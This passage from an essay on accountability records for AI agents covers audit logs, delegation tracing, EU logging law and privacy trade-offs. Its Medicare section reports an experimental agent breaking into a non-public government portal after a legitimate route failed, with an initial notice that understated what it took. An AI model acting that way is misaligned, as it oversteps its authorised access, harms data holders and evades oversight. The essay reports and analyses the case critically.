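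Suppose an economy seat cost £120 and the agency's agent bought a business-class seat for £640. The user's agent may have dropped the word "cheap" when it passed on the request. The agency's agent may have received the word and ignored it, perhaps because the agency earns more on expensive tickets. Or the airline's agent may have reported that economy was sold out when it wasn't. The airline's booking record would show the same passenger, cabin and price in all three cases.

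To place the fault, somebody would need most of the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it would help to settle | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request, and any approval before payment | Whether the user set a limit or accepted the ticket | The user and the operator of the user's agent |
| The message from the user's agent to the agency's agent | Whether the request for a cheap fare got through | The operator of the user's agent, and the agency |
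| Any spending limit sent with that message | Whether the agency's agent exceeded its authority | The operator of the user's agent, and the agency |
| The fares the agency's agent found, and how it chose | Whether it passed over a cheaper seat | The agency |
| The messages between the agency's agent and the airline's agent | Who proposed business class, and whether the airline disclosed the cancellation terms | The agency and the airline |
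| The seats on sale at that moment | Whether economy was available | The airline |
| The contracts and terms of service | What each company owed the others and the user | The parties to each contract |

When two companies exchange messages, each has a copy of every message, so an investigator can compare the copies. But if one of them is a travel agency, its reasons for choosing a fare are only in its own records. If the agency was at fault, it holds the decisive evidence and has the most reason to keep it private. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party record its own part under a shared identifier, but they say this doesn't solve the problem if a service refuses to record what happened or if operators collude.

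Even complete messages might not settle who is to blame. If the user's agent wrote "book the best flight", the mistake looks like that agent's. But if the agency had promised its customers that its agent would confirm any fare above £300, the agency would share the blame. "Cheap" is also open to interpretation, since £640 might be a bargain for business class. A travel agent who knew that the user had always flown economy would probably not have made that mistake.

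The user also needs somewhere to take the dispute, such as the agency's complaints department, a card company or a small claims court. It would help if the law required the seller to refund the user first and then recover the money from whichever company was at fault. The user would then need only the request and the ticket as evidence, and the companies, which hold the rest, would have to work out which of them was responsible. The seller would sometimes pay for another company's mistake, at least until it recovered the money.

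### What public documents say about checks and remedies

Shi and DiFranzo examined how much an outsider can learn about the checks and remedies around an agent's actions. They collected 63 public documents about AI systems that act through tools. Forty-six were research papers, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One researcher judged how clearly each document described the functions on a list.

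| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

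No document about a working agent clearly described how to challenge the agent's decisions. The only clear description was in a paper on the design of contestable AI in general.

The counts depend partly on how Shi and DiFranzo chose and coded the documents. They looked for documents with plenty of detail about how agents run, rather than sampling at random, and included only those that described at least one mechanism through which the system acts. That requirement made a high count for tools very likely. The coding was also stricter for the lower rows. A statement that a human is "in the loop" counted as partial unless the document made clear when the human stepped in and for which actions, and retrying a failed task didn't count as repair. Clear and partial cases together come to 60 documents for traces, 46 for checkpoints, 40 for repair and 29 for challenges. The order stays the same,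 but the gap is much smaller than 37 to 1.

No second researcher checked the coding. A document may also leave out parts of the system it describes. A paper on how an agent edits code has little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and a company may deal with complaints in its terms of service. Shi and DiFranzo limit their claim to what is publicly visible, so the audit doesn't show how many agents lack a way to undo or challenge an action. It does suggest that someone harmed by an agent would more easily find information about what the agent can do than about how to get a mistake corrected.

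### People who never used the agent

The person with a complaint often didn't give the agent its task. The flight booking may include a second traveller who never spoke to any agent. In the manager's case, the people whose pay the report may reveal didn't ask for it and can't open the logs.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that such a person needs fairly little: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a route to correction. The northern salesperson could receive a short notice saying that at 09:16 an agent working for the sales manager had posted a figure derived from pay data, that HR had opened the data to the manager for a pay review, and that HR would deal with complaints. A reference number on the notice would let HR find the right record without asking the salesperson to describe events they never saw.

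The full transcript would be a worse answer because it might contain everyone else's pay. Other readers need more. An auditor needs the policy versions and permissions that applied, and an engineer needs the detailed sequence of calls. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each reader a separate view, all tied to the same underlying record so that a later explanation can't diverge from it.

The notice matters most, because people can't challenge an action they don't know about. Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 of the 63 documents clearly discussed effects on third parties, but few of those described how the people affected would hear of an action or contest it. To give notice, an organisation must also be able to work out whom an action affected. The manager's firm could do that only if it knew that "14.0" came from the pay table.

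### Who knew what about the Medicare breach

In a breach in Australia, the affected party depended on the actor for nearly all its evidence. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without all the safeguards of its public products. It had an agent research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to the company's statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), its models should answer such questions from published statistics.

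The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI says its review has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct much of what followed. Times in the table are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Most reports date the breach to 18 June, which is the date in universal time.

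| Date | Event | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach while reviewing past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | Nobody new, because the email goes unnoticed that day |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check | The agency's security team |
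| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw and the agency takes the portal offline | More executives, and the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs the responsible minister's advisers | The minister's office |
| 19 September | The minister's team informs other ministers' offices | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

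Services Australia could examine its own server but noticed nothing for nearly three months. OpenAI says the agent sent its commands through the public reporting interface without a private account or password, so no account name connected them with the company. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

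OpenAI had records of the run, but nobody there had looked at the relevant one. The company found the breach only after the Hugging Face incident led it to search billions of past runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

The first account Services Australia received also differed from the one OpenAI later published. The email of 10 September said the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister eight days later said the same. But according to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement at the end of September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The review may have found more in the meantime, or the two texts may use "credentials" differently. Services Australia was right to keep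 checking its logs against the email, because the logs were evidence that OpenAI didn't control.

In other cases the agencies held the missing evidence. OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key to the reporting system of Victoria's health information agency and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI's transcripts could show what the agents took, but OpenAI says it is unclear how accessible the statistics should have been, because that depends on the agency's access policies.

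### Explanations without much consequence

Kwon gave the committee two reasons for the delay. OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He also thought staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This would help explain why the news went to a security inbox, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister nine days earlier. The breach didn't come up then, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

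OpenAI's delay in giving notice left a vulnerable portal online for about a month after the company knew of the flaw. Wanting the facts first is reasonable, since an early notice may be wrong, but OpenAI's notice was wrong about credentials even after the delay. Kwon told the committee that the company had learned to notify people even with partial information. It now monitors models in training in real time, which he said had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

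Witnesses at a hearing can also give wrong answers. A committee member asked whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to write the notification email. Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. Guardian Australia then reported that staff had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final text. The example is minor, but it shows why a forum needs to be able to question a witness again using other evidence.

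The committee could question and criticise OpenAI, and the chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". But The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon instead. The consequences for OpenAI were mostly bad publicity and promises to do better. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law, and the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Companies could also choose whether to report such a breach.

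In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including mandatory reporting within a set time. It plans to put legislation before Parliament in 2027 for the safety rules and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Developers would also have to let outsiders evaluate their models, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

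Officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. A prosecutor might then not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the agent to enter the portal, and could focus on whether the company had taken adequate precautions. Test results and records of safety decisions would then matter more than the agent's transcript. Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to hand over evidence that nobody else has.

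The government had to answer for its own conduct too. Its emails and texts became public because a senator asked for them and a minister tabled them. They show two things that no server log would have contained. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the first word to the prime minister's office, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without the agency's consent.

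### What European law requires of logs

The European Union's AI Act goes further than Australian law on record-keeping. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the Act treats record-keeping as a separate duty from technical documentation and human oversight. Its logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in employment, education and law enforcement.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
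|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |

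These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Article 12 mostly sets purposes for the log and specifies few of its fields. The recorded events must help people identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. A regulator could argue that a log can't serve these purposes without some context, because nobody can recognise a leak of pay data from a line that contains only "post". But the article doesn't mention delegations, an organisation's conventions, how a figure was derived or the permissions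 in force.

The act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Logs of its use must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The database and the input are a small part of data lineage, and the verifiers' names identify some of the people responsible. So the act requires some context where lawmakers thought the stakes were high enough, but it doesn't require a record of why a particular search was permitted.

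If the manager's firm were in the EU, much of that morning's activity might fall outside these rules. Software intended for decisions about people's terms of employment can count as high-risk, so the rules might cover an agent built for pay reviews, but they probably wouldn't cover a general office agent that summarises sales. The logs of the file store, HR system and chat service aren't logs of an AI system unless those services are part of one. In the flight example, each company would at most have to keep the logs under its own control, and the three articles wouldn't require the companies to link them.

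Six months may also be too short. The reviewer who opened the manager's log in April would still find the record of an event in January, but someone who discovered the leak in August might not. OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times, so by the October hearing it included runs that were about eleven months old. A company that kept logs only for the legal minimum could have deleted the records of many of those runs.

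The act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems, reached the international voting draft stage in 2025. Its scope covers common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use alongside a risk management system, so what a developer logs would depend heavily on which risks it had identified. The scope does not mention any of the four kinds of missing context, though a developer who had thought about pay data reaching the wrong channel might record the channel's members. Such standards are also voluntary, but a provider that follows one the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

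The General Data Protection Regulation may be more useful to the salesperson whose pay leaked than the newer AI Act. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them, but posting a report isn't obviously a decision about anyone. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation why it used their data and who received it. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that this right covers the date and purpose of each occasion when staff looked up a customer's data, but not usually the names of the staff. The HR system's log line for 09:07 would show the salesperson the date but not the purpose.

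## Recording more context: designs, costs and objections

HR can tell the salesperson why the agent opened the pay table only if somebody recorded the purpose that morning. Kühlewind and Birkholz, who used the cheap flight as an example, have designed a way to record much more of an action's context, even when several companies take part. Their design would link the 09:07 read to the pay review and preserve many of the permissions behind it, but it wouldn't show where "14.0" came from. It would also leave the firm with a detailed file on the manager.

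### Separate records and a shared thread

In this design, the user's software records what the user asked for and approved. The agent records what it did and what authority it passed on. Each service records requests as it received them, not as the agent describes them.

The audit context, a small set of identifiers sent with every request, links these records. It identifies the whole job, the previous event, the actor, the person the actor works for and the current permissions. The agent can send it inside the access token or in the headers of a web request. When the agent asks the HR system for the pay table, the HR system copies the identifiers into its own record, so a reviewer can later match that record to the manager's request.

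The draft defines four types of record.

| Record | What it captures | In the manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, instructions, approvals, refusals and replies | The manager's two requests |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, where it took effect | The read at 09:07 and the post at 09:16 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and until when | The office agent handing the pay review to a payroll agent |
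| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, who made it and what triggered it | The manager approving access to the pay table |

The draft is unclear about who writes the action record. In its overview, the agent writes action records and the services write separate "service records", but service records aren't among the four record types. Who writes the record matters in a dispute because only the service's version is independent of the agent. A cautious firm would keep both versions and compare them.

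The records then go to an auditing service, which puts them in a common form, signs them and stores them. Kühlewind and Birkholz want this service to be independent of the user, the agent and the tools. They also describe a simpler arrangement in which each agent keeps its own store and sends copies to the agents it deals with, but they note that this requires more trust in whoever runs the agent.

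Two further checks, attestation and a transparency log, are optional. Attestation is evidence that a record is authentic. It can be as weak as the record-maker's own signature or as strong as an outside verifier's check of what software was running and how it was configured. A transparency log is a list that even its operator can only add to. It issues a receipt for each record, so if the firm went back in April and rewrote the record of the 09:16 post, the new version wouldn't match the receipt from January.

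Neither check ensures that the record is accurate. If the agent's software attached the post to the wrong request by mistake, the firm would have a record that was attested and registered but still incorrect. The design is also meant for reviews after the event, so it wouldn't have helped someone deciding at 09:16 whether to approve the post.

### The manager's morning, rewritten

To use all the record types, the case needs two extra details. The manager has to approve access to the pay table, and the office agent passes the pay review to a payroll agent. Let int-001 be the request for the sales summary and int-002 the request for the pay review. Shortened, three of the records might look like this:

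```
Authorization transition
{ "event_id": "auth-001", "parent_id": "int-002", "timestamp": "09:06:40",
  "previous_state": { "scope": ["files", "customers", "chat"] },
  "new_state": { "scope": ["files", "customers", "chat", "pay_table.read"] },
  "trigger": "user_approval", "actor": "sales-manager" }

Delegation
{ "event_id": "del-001", "parent_id": "auth-001", "timestamp": "09:07:15",
  "delegator": "office-agent", "delegatee": "payroll-agent",
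  "scope": ["pay_table.read"],
  "constraints": { "expires_at": "09:37:15" } }

Action
{ "event_id": "act-005", "parent_id": "int-001", "timestamp": "09:16:03",
  "actor": "office-agent", "on_behalf_of": "sales-manager",
  "action": { "target": "chat", "operation": "post" },
  "delegation_chain": ["sales-manager", "office-agent"],
  "authorization": { "scope": ["chat"], "expires_at": "10:00:00" } }
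```

A reviewer follows the parent identifiers backwards. The post leads directly to the sales summary. The record of the pay-table read, not shown here, would have del-001 as its parent, and del-001 leads through the manager's approval to the pay review.

The third record is worse than the original log line in one respect, because it omits the file and its destination, which the log line gave as "report.docx -> sales-team". The draft's sample action record names a service and an operation but has no field for either of these details. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders, so a finished format would presumably add the missing fields.

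| Omission | What the new records add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Both requests, and a path from each action to one of them | Assurance that the agent's software chose the right path |
| Meaning | The manager's own words | The open quarter, the distributor's staff and the old phone call |
| Data lineage | The order of events, and hashes of what the tools returned | Whether "14.0" came from the budget or the pay table |
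| Security context | Permissions, approvals and expiry times during the run | HR's purpose, the table's sensitivity label and the channel's members |

The gain is largest for relationships. But each sample record has one parent, so an action that served both requests could be listed under only one of them.

For data lineage, the hashes help only with exact copies. If the agent had posted the pay table unchanged, the posted file's hash would match the hash of the table the HR system returned. But a report containing one ratio calculated from the table has a different hash.

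The transition records let reviewers reconstruct the permissions at any moment of the run, so they don't judge the January read by April's settings. But HR gave the manager access to the table on 1 December, weeks before this run, and the sample record shows what the permission allows but has no field for its purpose.

If agents and services each record every call, this added context turns the five log lines into at least fourteen records: two requests, one approval, one delegation, five actions recorded by the agents and the same five recorded by the services.

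### A draft and a discussion

The September 2026 version of this individual draft has no formal standing with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and expires in March 2027 unless its authors renew it.

In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on the subject, titled *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The request's status changed to "declined" in July. By then, some engineers had raised problems. In the mailing-list exchange *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati remarked that the work seemed to overlap a good deal with that of existing groups, including the OAuth group.

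Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on cases where one step in a chain uses a browser cookie or an API key (a fixed password for programs) instead of OAuth. The manager's firm would face this problem if its pay system were old and accepted only an API key. The agent could still send the audit context in a header, but nothing would link that context to the key used to open the table.

The session took place at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF defines in *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* as an initial discussion of a topic. The agenda ruled out presentations of solution drafts, gave Kühlewind ten minutes for an overview of the architecture, and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible working group. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) mentions the session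 among the meetings on agent identity but reports no decision, so it remains unclear whether the IETF will form a group. Even if it does, the group could choose a different design.

### What ordinary tracing does instead

Firms that trace their agents today are more likely to use something like OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. These have fields for an agent's name, identifier and description, but leave out message content by default.

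This default suits engineers, who can often find a slow or broken call from its name, duration and error type. It is much less useful to an investigator. But if a firm records message content, the manager's conversations, and perhaps the pay table, go into a monitoring system that many engineers may be able to search.

Kühlewind and Birkholz think the web's standard format for passing trace identifiers could carry their audit context if someone extends it to cover identity, delegation and permissions. They have not yet settled in the draft how their scheme would fit with OpenTelemetry. In the meantime, a firm could get part of the benefit from the single task identifier that Auth0 recommends.

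### Records that expose people

A record detailed enough to clear the manager would also reveal a lot about the manager, the sales staff and anyone else the agent dealt with. Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and find that each can take forms that vary in how intrusive and informative they are. They consider such measures a necessary part of governing agents, but privacy and the concentration of power are among their concerns. They call for a better understanding of the measures rather than immediate adoption.

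Flanagan worries most about records of intent, which can reveal far more than a log of visits to airline websites. For example, a traveller might ask an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company involved in the booking needs to know all of this, but several of them might be able to piece it together if the same identifier followed the request everywhere.

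Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the audit context can reveal the rough size of a job, who took part earlier and how the work was divided. They add that people already use ordinary tracing data for profiling and for planning attacks. Even a receipt from a transparency log shows that an interaction happened at a certain time.

They suggest several protections. The audit record can hold a hash of a conversation or tool result while the content is stored elsewhere. A firm can encrypt the chain's identifier so that only a particular auditor can read it, or use a different identifier with each service. It can also replace the list of earlier actors with a meaningless code at the firm's border and keep the key.

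These would help, but a plain hash protects short, predictable content poorly. There are only about 100,000 whole-pound salaries between £20,000 and £120,000, and a computer could hash all of them in well under a second and look for a match. The firm would need to combine each salary with a secret random value before hashing it. Whoever holds the key to the border codes can link everything the codes separate, and if the firm loses the key, an auditor can't make those links.

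Full copies are riskiest for the people whose data the agent handles. If the audit store kept the table the agent read at 09:07, everyone with access to the store could look up the sales staff's pay. The firm would have kept the table to help investigate a possible leak, but the data could then leak from the audit store too.

### Records that change how people work

According to Shi and DiFranzo, research by Chappidi and colleagues (2025) shows that keeping records for accountability can rearrange an organisation's work, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance.

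This could happen with agents because an agent's record is also a record of its user. A year of the manager's interaction records would show when they start work, which tasks they hand over, how often they change their mind and how long they take to approve a request. The firm might have collected this to check on the agent, but a director could use it in the manager's pay review.

Staff who expect that would adapt. The manager might settle awkward questions by phone, or use a private AI account that the firm doesn't monitor. They might also write instructions with a future auditor in mind, adding "in line with company policy" to every request. Staff at the clinic Garfinkel studied did something similar when they assembled files that could make their dealings look proper. The firm would then have longer but less informative records.

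The same may be true of agents, whose written reasoning could become less candid if a firm used it to penalise them.

But thin records can also hurt workers. If an outsider planted the instruction that caused the leak, a record of where that instruction came from would be the manager's best defence. Monitored workers may therefore have good reason to want more context recorded, provided that they can see it too and the firm can't use it for anything else.

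That condition is hard to guarantee. The firm can promise to read the records only after an incident, but access controls don't enforce limits on why someone opens a record, as the HR system showed. The firm could make everyone who opens the audit store give a reason, and let staff see who has looked at their records and why. This wouldn't prevent misuse, but it would make misuse riskier. These rules would be much easier to introduce before the store exists than after managers have got used to consulting it.

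### Context that needs more context

Another objection is that a record of context can never be complete, because each thing a firm records needs context of its own. Suppose the log of the 09:16 post includes the note "figures provisional". An outside reviewer has to ask what that means, so somebody adds "finance has not closed the quarter". Now the reviewer needs to know whether a quarter closes when the finance director signs it off or when the auditors finish. The answer will contain another term that somebody has to explain.

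Put as an argument, it runs:

1. To judge an action, a reviewer needs its context.
2. A record of context is a piece of text, and a reader needs further context to understand it.
3. So no finite record contains everything a reviewer needs.

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed the same difficulty with rules in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If we always needed an interpretation to follow a rule, we would need a second interpretation to apply the first, and so on. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show it in how they follow or break the rule.

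His answer points to the weak step in the argument. The second premise is true, but the reader may already have the further context, so it doesn't have to be in the record. Someone in the firm's finance department knows what "provisional" means and can stop at the first note. An outside auditor needs two or three more, as Berg and Goorman's law would predict, but any particular reader needs only a finite number.

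A reviewer also needs only enough context to choose between the explanations that are still plausible. For "14.0", it would be enough to know which sheet the agent took the staff cost from, without the history of the budget or a definition of "staff".

The objection is right that a firm cannot record so much that nobody would have to exercise judgement. These replies also leave a more modest version of it unanswered, which is that the firm has to choose what to record before it knows what the dispute will be about. In January nobody may have thought the distributor's ownership worth noting, and by April the whole case could depend on it. A partial remedy is to record the name of someone who can explain an arrangement instead of trying to write all of it down, though this works only until that person leaves.

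### Choosing what to record

A firm can't record everything, so it has to choose based on what the record is for. Flanagan points out that establishing liability, blocking malicious requests and giving agents better service require different information, and that some of these purposes may not require identifying the agent.

A rough calculation helps to separate cheap facts from expensive ones. Suppose one action in 10,000 leads to a dispute, a certain fact would settle one dispute in five, and settling it is worth £50,000 to the firm. (All three figures are invented.) Having that fact on record is then worth on average

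1/10,000 × 1/5 × £50,000 = £1 per action

Storing a policy version or a list of channel members costs far less than that. If the manager's time is worth £40 an hour, asking them to spend half a minute explaining each action costs about 33p, so it would be worthwhile. If disputes were ten times rarer, the fact would be worth only 10p, and the firm should record it only if software can do so automatically. This calculation leaves out harm to the people whom the record exposes, which may justify omitting a fact even when storing it is almost free.

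Official requirements for agents are still at an early stage. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology received about 650 responses to a paper on agent identity, and is looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated what. These requirements mostly concern relationships, the kind of context that software already has the best tools for.

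Four compromises could reduce the exposure without giving up most of the evidence. The simplest is to store references instead of copies, as with policy version numbers. The record of the post could contain a pointer to the channel's membership list and a hash of the report. This suits the security context well, because its parts already exist as settings and documents. But a reference doesn't preserve what it points to. If somebody edits report.docx in February and the firm keeps no old versions, the hash will show that the file has changed but not what the sales team saw.

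Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that a summary written for a particular reader, such as the short notice to the salesperson, can omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. The firm under scrutiny will often prepare the summary, so the salesperson needs someone independent, such as an auditor, who can compare it with the full record.

Keeping records for only a short time protects everybody in them, but it is the riskiest of the compromises, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach showed. It seems better to keep different material for different periods. A firm might delete message text after a few months, keep the bare sequence of actions and permissions for a year or two, and suspend deletion when a complaint arrives. Some slow-moving disputes would still arise after the text had been deleted.

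The last compromise, marking what is unknown, adds almost no personal data. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow an action record to state that evidence about the agent's software was unavailable, and firms could extend the idea to every kind of context. Attached to the 09:16 post, it might look like this:

```
request:            int-001, linked by the agent's software
staff_cost_source:  unknown, not collected
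channel_members:    list of 15 Jan, held by the chat service
hr_purpose:         withheld from this view, held by HR
draft_sharing:      unwritten agreement, ask the head of partnerships
```

Brömme's monitor can also return "unknown", but this record adds the reason for each gap. A reviewer who sees "withheld" can ask HR for the information, but asking is probably useless if the record says "not collected". If no reason were required, a firm could write "unknown" wherever the truth was inconvenient. Even with reasons, an outsider would sometimes have to check that the firm hadn't deliberately avoided collecting inconvenient information.
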